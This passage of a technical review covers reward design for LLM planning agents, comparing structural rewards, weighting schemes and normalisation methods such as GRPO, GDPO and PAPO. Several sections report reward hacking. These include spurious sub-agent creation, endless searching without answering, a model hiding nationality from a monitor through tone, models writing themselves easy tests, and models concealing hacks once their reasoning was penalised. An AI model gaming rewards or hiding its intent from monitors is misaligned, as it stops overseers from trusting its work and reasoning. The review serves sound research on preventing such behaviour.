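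For any finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Restricting attention to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not guarantee this, and neither does excluding policies that randomise a lot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This is useful for deciding whether to replace one with the other, but it doesn't cover the policies that training produces along the way.

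The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but training visits only a few policies, so the theorem doesn't predict what will happen to a particular trained model. Training with Zhu and colleagues' hackable reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's share of successful trips from zero to 39.9%. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, it counts a policy in which a dishwashing robot solves climate change while earning little proxy reward, although the robot is unlikely to learn such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition clearly too restrictive. How often hacking occurs is an empirical question, and Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

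A trainer therefore can't certify a structural reward by inspecting its formula, and has to measure task success during training. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies that training can reach or how hard it optimises the proxy.

### Counting instead of checking

The simplest loophole is a reward that counts something good plans tend to contain. Counting is attractive because it needs no judgement, but a model can raise the count without improving the plan. Hussain and colleagues' search-breadth score, which rises with every extra search, is a mild example.

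*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a reward of this kind and several safeguards against abuse. The model acts as an orchestrator, which can hand subtasks to copies called sub-agents that run at the same time. The Kimi team trains only the orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents fixed, so that it does not have to work out which of them caused a failure. The orchestrator's reward is

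r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf is the reward for the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks.

The Kimi team added r_parallel because an orchestrator can end up doing all the work itself, a failure the team calls "serial collapse". If it never divides the work, training provides no evidence about whether dividing it would help. But a reward for creating sub-agents can cause the opposite failure, "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the work meaningfully. For example, a Lisbon planner could send eight sub-agents to look for the same hotel. The team uses r_finish to discourage this, since a sub-agent earns nothing under that term if its task can't be completed.

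A finished subtask can still be useless. All eight hotel searches might finish, but so would eight requests for tomorrow's weather. r_finish rewards completed subtasks rather than the number of sub-agents, but it doesn't check whether the answer needed their work. The team's second safeguard is to reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end neither creating sub-agents nor finishing subtasks earns any reward by itself.

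The third safeguard is a limit on time measured in critical steps:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

Here t runs over the stages of the task, S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that sub-agent i takes. Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage counts. Suppose the Lisbon flight search takes four steps, the hotel search six and the forecast two, and the orchestrator takes one step to start each stage. Running the three sub-agents one after another takes 5 + 7 + 3 = 15 critical steps, and running them together takes 1 + 6 = 7. Adding a fourth sub-agent that takes five steps on an unrequested restaurant search leaves the total at 7. Splitting the hotel search between two sub-agents that take three steps each instead lowers the total to 5. Padding therefore brings neither benefit nor penalty under this measure.

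In the published training curves, accuracy and parallelism rise together, the opposite of the failure defined above. On tasks that require wide searches, the system with sub-agents was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the F1 score for the items it found from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures show the effect of adding sub-agents, but not what any of the three safeguards contributed, since there is no comparison with a version that lacked one.

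*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) interprets the reduction to zero as a way to stop the orchestrator from collecting the extra rewards by creating needless sub-agents. It also notes that the public material lacks the detail needed to reproduce the method. Unlike the Kimi team, it describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speed-up over working serially, not for creating sub-agents. Such a reward would be much harder to earn by adding needless sub-agents, so r_finish would be less necessary.

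Correct answers dropped by 2 points when Luo and colleagues kept their reward weights fixed. This is the closest evidence for the measured effect of withdrawing extra rewards. It gives some support for withdrawing them, but it comes from a far smaller model and doesn't show that the fixed weights led to hacking.

*SwarmBench* (2026) measured how well models divide work after training. Its parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, and its parallelism gain is the time the work would take serially divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. A reward for the rate would therefore have favoured Kimi K2.5 over Gemini 3 Flash, even though Gemini 3 Flash had the larger gain. Kimi K2.5's high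 rate might be a lasting effect of training with r_parallel, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Rewarding activity without completion

A reward can check that every step is genuine and still give the agent no incentive to finish. The clearest measured case in planning comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in at most four turns. In this task, DARS rewarded the model for progress along a chain of facts it had to find, ending with the answer.

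The team combined this graph credit with commitment terms, which reward or penalise the agent according to whether it answers. The agent gets +0.5 when it first establishes the answer, −0.8 if it never does, and −0.3 for committing to an answer without support. The team then trained versions with only one of the two components, chose the best checkpoint of each on 350 validation questions, and tested it on another 350:

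| Added to the outcome-based method | Best checkpoint | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GiGPO) | Step 600 | 39.5% |
| Commitment terms only | Step 100 | 24.6% |
| Graph credit only | Step 80 | 36.9% |
| Both, with step rewards at half scale | Step 410 | 39.7% |
| Both | Step 490 | 41.6% |

With graph credit alone, the model peaked early and later collapsed. From step 330 onwards, it made three searches for every validation question and answered none correctly. The table doesn't show this collapse because its 36.9% comes from the checkpoint at step 80. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse but still left the model 2.6 points below the baseline.

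An agent could earn most of the reward just by searching. If a question requires two facts and an answer, finding both facts raises the potential to 2/3 before any clipping, and the agent keeps that credit even if it runs out of turns without answering. Penalties for lost progress avoided a collapse in the team's household experiment, but they don't help here because the agent loses no progress by not answering.

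The outcome reward did not prevent this. Once every rollout in a group fails, it provides no signal to offset the graph credit. That would explain why the model did not recover, although the team did not test the explanation.

The penalty for never answering works much like Grześ's remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. An agent that has found two facts has at most 0.67 in credit, so losing 0.8 more than cancels it. This holds for questions that require up to four facts. But the commitment terms don't give the agent a reason to search. With these terms alone, the model stopped searching, probably because the penalty is 0.3 for an unsupported guess and 0.8 for never answering.

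Together, the two components beat the baseline by 2.1 points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each version was trained only once, and the model trained with step rewards at half scale gained only 0.2 points. The two failures are much less likely to be due to chance. In another comparison, which used smaller commitment terms and trained and tested on the same 700 questions, the combined reward scored 43.1% and the baseline 38.7%. Scores rose somewhat more on questions that needed several searches than on questions that needed one, but they fell on one of the multi-search datasets.

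Gates on committing to an answer may fix a problem in one task but be unnecessary in another. In mathematics without tools, a 1.7-billion-parameter model using DARS scored 57.1% with these gates and 58.2% without them. A model that writes a single solution has fewer ways to delay its answer than one that can always run another search.

### Satisfying the judge

When a language model judges which steps count as progress, the policy can also earn reward by producing attempts that the judge overrates. The DARS annotator overrated attempts before it had clearer instructions.

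Besides rewriting the instructions, Chen and colleagues tried a second check on the shopping simulation, for failed rollouts whose final potential the annotator had put at 0.75 or higher. The annotator is called again to name a requirement that the agent missed, and the program marks that requirement as broken at the last step. In the Lisbon case, an agent that had done everything except stay under 800 euros would lose credit for the budget. The check raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 67.7% to 69.6%, while its task score hardly changed (85.8% to 85.6%). In the household simulation, the check applied to only 0.1% of failed rollouts and had no measurable effect.

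The 1.9-point gain is small, and it doesn't show that the policy had learned to exploit the annotator. Random annotator mistakes would also mislead training, and correcting them could help just as much. Tracking whether failed rollouts with high marks become more common during training would help distinguish exploitation from random mistakes. The growing number of tool calls under Li, Hu and Wang's judge is ambiguous in the same way.

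In the mathematics experiments, making the judge's marks follow success more closely did not improve training. The correlation between the final potential and a correct answer was only 0.47 for rollouts from the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.22 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The team tried fixing one breakdown of each problem instead of letting the annotator make a new one for every rollout. This raised the potential's ability to separate right from wrong attempts from 0.86 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the score after training was 57.0%, compared with 58.2% for the standard method.

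This probably happened because the new marks moved credit to the end of failed attempts. The number of credited segments in the middle of a failed attempt fell from 1.8 to 1.3. A structural score that matched success perfectly would add no information to the outcome reward, because it could not distinguish one failed attempt from another. To be useful, a structural reward has to credit some failed attempts, which also makes it possible to exploit.

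### Outcome rewards have loopholes too

Defenders of structural rewards can reply that an outcome reward is also a proxy. In Chen and colleagues' search experiments, a model trained with GiGPO on outcomes alone answered 31% of 350 held-out questions without searching, while the DARS model searched before every answer. Exact match gives a lucky guess or a remembered fact the same reward as an answer the model looked up, so if the trainer wants an agent that checks its facts, the outcome-trained model can earn the reward without doing so.

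This is a milder failure than endless searching. A model that skips the search still has to produce the right answer to earn any reward, and skipping is sensible if it already knows the fact. Skipping becomes a problem when the stored answer is out of date, as with the price of a Lisbon hotel. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as descriptive rather than causal, so it doesn't establish that graph credit taught the model to search. But it weakens the claim that rewarding only the outcome avoids proxies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies equally to any outcome check that leaves out part of what the user wants.

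## How should the levels be combined and weighted?

A trainer can choose good reward components and still combine them badly. Suppose one Lisbon planner copies the reference plan and gets an edge F1 of 1, but fails because its trip costs 950 euros. Another sends the forecast to the budget step and gets an edge F1 of only 0.75, but succeeds because its trip stays under 800 euros. How the trainer combines the structural and outcome scores determines which plan training favours.

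### Sums, gates, priorities and schedules

The table applies four common rules to these plans. "Match" is edge F1, and "success" and "valid" are 0 or 1.

| Rule | Reward | Copied plan | Unusual plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 × match + success | 5 | 4.75 |
| Validity gate | valid × (5 × match + success) | 5 | 4.75 |
| Strict priority | success + 0.25 × match | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| Schedule | w × match + success, with w falling from 5 to 0 | 5, falling to 0 | 4.75, falling to 1 |

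Under the weighted sum, the unusual plan loses a quarter of the match score, so with any match weight above 4, that loss outweighs the reward for its success. The gate stops plans that don't parse from earning any reward, but both of these plans parse, so the trainer still has to choose weights for the rest of the reward.

Strict priority keeps the lower-ranked component too small to outweigh the higher-ranked one. A perfect match adds only 0.25, so a failed trip can't earn more than a successful one. If every trip in a group fails, GRPO scales up the small differences in match to the same scale as reward differences in other groups, so the planner still learns from them.

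With a schedule, the copied plan can earn the higher reward early in training but not late. In this example the order flips when w drops below 4. If the weight reaches zero before the planner has begun to succeed, the all-fail groups return. The evidence for schedules is mixed. Luo and colleagues' model did worse with fixed weights, while the curriculum on TravelPlanner beat the dense reward in some settings and trailed it in others. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule to move weight towards a stricter test. Its model turns an image into a small graph of facts, and during a warm-up period the weight shifts from answers based on the image to answers based on the graph alone.

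### The right components with the wrong weights

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call a reward misweighted if it captures the same goals as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. They distinguish this from using the wrong measure of a goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and from measuring a goal in only some places. A travel reward that values varied restaurants above the budget is misweighted if the user cares about both. Giving too much weight to matching a reference plan is a different mistake, because the user never asked for a match.

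The team trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Four of the rewards were misweighted, and only one of these, which penalised lane changes too lightly, led to a drop in the true reward. Of the other five, four led to a drop. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a wrong weight is often less harmful than a wrong measure.

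The harm from misweighting can also appear late in training, so early checks can miss it. The Atari reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. At first, the flawed reward and the true reward rose together, but with longer training the true reward fell. These were small game and control agents, not language models. For language models, the closest evidence is that Dou and colleagues' plan reward lost almost all of its benefit when they weighted it too heavily.

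### When different weights share a best policy

Zhu and colleagues' argument that their travel rewards share a best policy holds for any weighted sum

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

with positive weights, provided that one plan can maximise every component at once. That plan then earns the most under any weights, and a plan that falls short on any component earns less. An itinerary that meets every constraint is such a plan.

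But a weak planner rarely produces that itinerary, and the weights determine which of its failures it learns from. Suppose the Lisbon request requires a private room as well as a price under 800 euros. Plan X meets all eight commonsense constraints but neither of these requirements, while Plan Y meets both requirements but only four commonsense constraints, so neither plan passes.

| Weights | Plan X | Plan Y | Perfect itinerary |
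|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense 1, requests 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Commonsense 3, requests 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

The perfect itinerary scores highest in both rows, but X and Y swap ranks. If a group contains only X and Y, GRPO gives the higher-scoring plan an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so tripling one weight reverses the whole update. Both weightings have the same best policy, but that doesn't show which update is more likely to lead to it.

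The argument fails altogether when no plan can maximise every component. If the reference plan always leads to an over-budget hotel, the planner cannot both match that plan and stay within budget. A reward for making few tool calls may likewise conflict with a reward for checking prices carefully. In such cases, changing the weights can change which policy is best.

### How one large penalty changes the other advantages

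Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a component's influence also depends on what else happens in the group. Here is what Wei and colleagues' penalty of −10 for an unreadable plan does to three readable Lisbon plans:

| Plan | Reward | Advantage in a group of four | Advantage without the unreadable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 10 | +1.09 | +1.41 |
| Leaves out the weather | 4.29 | +0.31 | −0.61 |
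| Sends the forecast to the budget step | 3.75 | +0.24 | −0.80 |
| Does not parse | −10 | −1.63 | |

GRPO reinforces the plan with no weather step only because another plan failed to parse. Early in training this may be reasonable, since a plan that parses but lacks a step is progress for a model whose plans mostly fail to parse. Later, an occasional formatting error in one plan causes GRPO to reinforce another plan that leaves out steps.

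The size of the penalty matters too. If the unreadable plan earned 0, the plan without weather would get an advantage of −0.06. That advantage becomes positive if the unreadable plan's reward is below about −0.88. At −100, the three readable plans would get advantages of +0.66, +0.54 and +0.53, so training would hardly distinguish between them. A designer might choose a huge penalty to show that validity matters most, but this weakens the signal about everything else. A gate that sets the reward to zero weakens that signal less.

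### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that GRPO loses information because it adds the rewards before normalising them. With two rollouts per group and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, the totals might be 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. The gap is twice as large in the second group, but so is the standard deviation. Normalising therefore gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size), so a rollout that receives both rewards gets the same advantage as one that receives only one.

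Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − μₙ)/σₙ

where μₖ and σₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k. If the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the rollouts, so the advantages are ±0.71. If they are 0 and 2, both rewards differ and the advantages are ±1.41. A final step normalises the advantages over the whole batch, which keeps their scale steady but leaves the second pair twice as large as the first.

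*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to rewards that take any value between 0 and 1, used there to train image captioning. If the trainer sums the rewards before computing advantages, an accurate but clumsy caption gets the same advantage as a fluent but inaccurate one with the same total.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't always distinguish such cases. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1. They say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added.

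In the tool-calling experiments, one reward checked the format of the output and the other compared the calls with stored correct ones. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. With 3 billion parameters, the gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting. Simply dropping the division by the standard deviation instead gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

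The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME problems, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets, were:

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

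GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. But neither method made the models more accurate on AIME than they were at the start, so GDPO's improvement was in the trade-off between accuracy and brevity. On the four easier benchmarks, GRPO was slightly more accurate in several cases. The experiments provide little direct evidence about plan graphs, since none of the rewards scored dependencies between steps.

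### When the easy reward takes over

Both methods reached nearly full length reward within about 100 updates, while correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length had little effect. With GDPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, 85.6% of AIME answers were too long before training. After training, the figure was 0.2% at a length weight of 1, 0.8% at 0.5, and 3.9% at 0.25. Giving an easy reward a small weight doesn't protect the hard goal if the policy can earn the easy reward quickly and almost every time.

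Liu and colleagues' remedy is to pay the easy reward only when the model has met the hard goal:

length reward = 1 if the answer is short and correct, and 0 otherwise

Without this condition, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn a total of 1. With it, they earn 0 and 1, so correctness always takes priority over length. The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, again with the percentage of over-long answers in brackets. The model scored 68.0% (54.2%) before training.

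| Length reward | Weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 1 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) |
| For any short answer | 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) |
| Only for short correct answers | 1 | 68.3% (10.7%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| Only for short correct answers | 0.25 | 70.6% (20.2%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

At a weight of 0.25, the condition added nearly 2 points of accuracy under either method, while switching from GRPO to GDPO added about half a point. Changing the reward's definition therefore mattered more than changing the normalisation, although part of the gain probably came from letting the model write longer answers. With the condition, lowering the weight also began to have a predictable effect, as each reduction led to more long answers.

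Under this condition, Liu and colleagues withhold the reward for the easy goal until the model meets the hard one. This is the reverse of a validity gate, which withholds the reward for the hard goal until the plan meets an easy requirement.

A gate makes sense when the easy requirement is a prerequisite. A plan that doesn't parse can't run, so any score for its arrows would be meaningless. But the policy must pass the gate fairly often, or whole groups get no reward. Hussain and colleagues switched to partial credit for malformed answers after a strict check made training unstable. A gate can also cover just one component. Ye and colleagues withhold their reward for good language when a caption is far longer or shorter than the reference, but still reward accuracy and coverage.

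Liu and colleagues' condition suits goals that have no value unless the task succeeds, such as a short answer or a small number of tool calls. It doesn't suit a structural reward meant to help a planner that never succeeds, because when every attempt in a group fails, the condition removes the structural reward too.

### Criticisms of separate normalisation

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, report far worse results for GDPO. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for correctness and length. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

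| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Rewards summed, then normalised | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Rewards normalised separately, then summed | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 42.2% | 47.5% |

Under GDPO, at least 97.8% of the answers kept to the length limit, so the easy reward seems to have dominated training completely. But the models in the third row were also trained with separate normalisation, and they did almost as well as those trained on summed rewards. Jiang and colleagues describe GDPO as differing from the third-row method in its final normalisation over the batch, so separate normalisation alone can't explain the collapse. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training occasionally failed without the batch step, and this conflict remains unexplained. In Jiang and colleagues' own tool-calling tests,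 GDPO scored 1.7 points higher than summed rewards at both model sizes.

Their alternative weights each normalised reward by its spread within the group. This cancels the earlier division by that spread, so two rollouts with the same total again get the same advantage. The method therefore can't outperform summed rewards by telling such rollouts apart. Its better results may come from smaller updates, since it shrinks the advantages when the rewards conflict. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also adjusts for how rewards vary together, but notes that on top of GDPO the adjustment may only rescale by a common factor.

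A more general weakness is that dividing by a small spread magnifies noise, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for GRPO. Suppose four plans have structural scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. After separate normalisation, the last plan gets +1.73 for structure, the same as the only successful plan of four would get for its outcome. If the two rewards were added before normalisation, the 0.01 difference would hardly matter next to the difference between success and failure.

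Outliers also remain a problem. If the unreadable Lisbon plan gets a match score of 0, the plan without weather still has a matching advantage of +0.53. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that GDPO's normalisation is highly sensitive to how each group's scores are distributed. It proposes a bounded scale that depends on the order of the scores and the gaps between them. A trainer could also exclude unreadable plans when comparing match scores.

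Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object that GDPO gives too much influence to rewards the policy has nearly mastered. For example, suppose eight of sixteen Lisbon rollouts succeed, and fifteen earn a second reward of 1 for using at most ten tool calls. The rollout that misses the second reward succeeds but takes twelve calls. It gets +1 for success and −√15 ≈ −3.87 for its calls, for a total of −2.87. Each failed rollout gets −1 for failing and +0.26 for its calls, for a total of −0.74. GDPO therefore discourages this successful rollout almost four times as strongly as a failed one.

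Wang and colleagues multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is that reward's batch average as a share of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the discount. With γ = 1 and this group as the whole batch, success keeps half its weight and the tool-call reward keeps a sixteenth. The successful trip then gets 0.5 − 0.24 = +0.26. The weights therefore follow the policy's scores instead of the number of updates. On mathematics, this method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, although each configuration was trained only once. The rule assumes that a low average leaves room for improvement. If many trip requests are impossible, the success reward would keep a high weight even when the planner can't do any better.

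### Letting success set the direction

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, apply strict priority to the advantages instead of the rewards. The trainer names one reward as primary, such as success, and another as auxiliary. Their method, PAPO, normalises each reward separately to get a primary advantage P and an auxiliary advantage Q, then combines them:

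A = P + αQ if P and Q have the same sign, or if either is zero

A = P × (1 − tanh(α|Q| / |P|)) if they have opposite signs

Here α sets the strength of the auxiliary reward, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. When the two rewards agree, they add up as usual. When they conflict, the auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage towards zero but can't reverse its sign. With α = 1, a success with P = 1 and Q = −1 keeps an advantage of 0.24.

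A rollout with a positive primary advantage is guaranteed to rank above one with a negative primary advantage. The signs of their final advantages are not guaranteed, because GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which can change them. The table shows the difference using the sixteen Lisbon rollouts as the whole batch. It gives their final advantages under equal weights, with γ and α set to 1.

| Rollouts | Summed rewards | GDPO | Wang and colleagues' discount | PAPO |
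|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 successes with few calls | +1.13 | +1.03 | +1.06 | +1.11 |
| 1 success with twelve calls | −0.88 | −2.36 | +0.53 | −0.18 |
| 8 failures with few calls | −0.88 | −0.61 | −0.99 | −0.95 |

Unlike summed rewards and GDPO, PAPO ranks the expensive success above every failure, but training still mildly discourages it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that signs can change in this way, and attribute the change to the shift in the reference point rather than to the auxiliary reward. Whatever the cause, the planner becomes slightly less likely to produce a good trip.

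The team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with correctness as the primary reward and staying within 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 53.4% before training, and 59.9% after training with PAPO, 51.0% with GRPO and 50.9% with GDPO. On tasks where the model had to decide whether to use a tool, PAPO reached 89.9%, GRPO 87.7% and GDPO 86.9%, with 0.25 to 0.33 tool calls per question.

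When the model always chose its most likely next token, PAPO also appeared to be the best at keeping answers short, with 87.6% within the limit against 81.2% for GRPO. When the team sampled answers at random, PAPO kept its lead in accuracy, at 60.0% against 52.5%, but stayed within the limit less often than GRPO (89.9% against 96.9%). It therefore protected correctness partly by giving up some brevity, as a priority rule should. These tests used a length reward that did not depend on correctness, so they don't show whether PAPO would beat Liu and colleagues' simpler condition.

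If every rollout fails the primary goal, P is zero throughout and the rule reduces to A = αQ. The final normalisation then removes α, so the update is based only on the auxiliary reward, at full strength. This helps if the reward is for correct dependencies, because a planner that never succeeds would still have something to learn from, but a reward for few tool calls would train it to give up on Lisbon after fewer searches.

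## Does a rewarded plan still show what the agent will do?

A written plan is useful to people as well as to the agent. Someone who reads the Lisbon plan in advance can notice that it has no budget step and object before the agent books anything. This works only if the agent follows the plan. If a program executes the plan directly, it runs the calls written there. But many agents write a plan and then choose each action themselves, with the plan as part of the text they are given. Rewarding the plan's form might then improve the plan without changing the agent's actions.

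### Rewarding steps that people approve

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, explain why their research organisation, Ought, was devoted to process-based systems, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step. At the other end of the spectrum, training optimises the whole system for its final result. A system trained this way may learn to game the measure of success, and some questions, such as long-range forecasts, have no result to measure for years. Supervising the steps avoids both problems if people can tell a good step from a bad one. One objection is that people might make better use of their limited time by specifying the outcome than by designing complicated processes.

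Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose an action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

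Suppose a reviewer gives two Lisbon plans an approval of 0.8 each, overlooking that Plan B's budget step leaves out hotel taxes. The omission makes the trip look cheaper, so Plan B later earns an outcome reward of 1 and Plan A earns 0.5. Ordinary training adds approval and outcome reward, so it favours Plan B by 1.8 to 1.3. MONA counts only the approval, so both plans earn 0.8 and the agent has no incentive to leave out the taxes, even though the reviewer missed the omission.

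The team tested the method on simulated loan applications with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first rewrites an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The team biased the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

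With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it summarised a teacher's finances favourably when she was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on its performance. Both methods used the same rewards, and the team ran each five times. People can read the rewritten application before the final decision, as they can a plan, but under ordinary training it conveyed nationality in a way the monitor almost entirely missed.

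An agent trained with MONA will almost always collect less measured reward than one trained to maximise the total. It also can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. But less measured reward doesn't always mean worse work. In an experiment where models wrote their own tests and then code to pass them, the MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, because the ordinary model had learned to set itself easy tests.

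Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about plans with dozens of tool calls.

The approval also must not depend on the action's outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed model made the decision from each rewrite, and the result served as the approval. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the fixed model, and the hacking returned. Dou and colleagues' plan reward has the same weakness because it depends on how often attempts under a plan succeed. Luo and colleagues avoid this weakness by rewarding a match with a reference plan, but they also reward the final answer, and GRPO applies the combined advantage to every token, including those in the plan. Hussain and colleagues'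 separately trained planner comes closer to MONA because it receives no reward for the final answer.

### Training that acts on written reasoning

Rewarding a model's text can change what it writes without changing what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

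If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking the vocabulary would have seen a steep improvement even though cheating had increased.

The strength of optimisation seems to matter. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that penalising reasoning about exploits produced more capable and better-aligned agents under light optimisation. Under heavy optimisation, the agents hid their intent and still cheated at a significant rate. A model can also leave information out without being penalised for mentioning it. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the model still encoded nationality without mentioning it. They think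 the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

These results concern reasoning and summaries, so applying them to plan rewards is an inference. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that helps to judge when that inference is reasonable. The test is whether text that earns a high text reward can also truthfully describe the work that earns a high outcome reward. If it can't, the two rewards conflict. In the paper's two test tasks, the reasoning became less informative only when the two rewards conflicted. A rule that all reasoning must be in capitals, for example, is harmless because a model can still describe its cheating in capitals.

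By this test, a check for cycles should be harmless too, because an honest plan can pass it. Rewarding a match with a reference plan is riskier. If the Lisbon agent gets better trips by checking the forecast before it chooses a hotel, it earns the most reward by writing the reference plan and then acting differently. This incentive exists only if the same agent writes the plan, chooses the actions and earns reward for both. In Wei and colleagues' system, GPT-4o executes the plan and the planner earns nothing for the result, so it would gain nothing from a misleading plan. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that conflicting rewards were significantly harder to optimise, so an agent's actions might start to differ from its plan only after a lot of training.

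### Rewarding reasoning that repeats the plan

A trainer could instead reward the agent for sticking to its plan. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, do this for questions that require several searches. Their model first writes an ordered list of sub-questions. For each one it then reasons, searches and summarises what it found. The reward compares each sub-question with the reasoning for the corresponding step:

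S = (1/K) Σ F1(p_k, t_k)

plan reward = 1 if S > 0.25, and S otherwise

Here K is the number of sub-questions, p_k is the k-th sub-question, and t_k is the reasoning for step k. F1 is calculated as it was for arrows, but counts shared tokens. The plan reward and a format reward, each with a weight of 0.1, apply only if the final answer shares no tokens with the stored answer.

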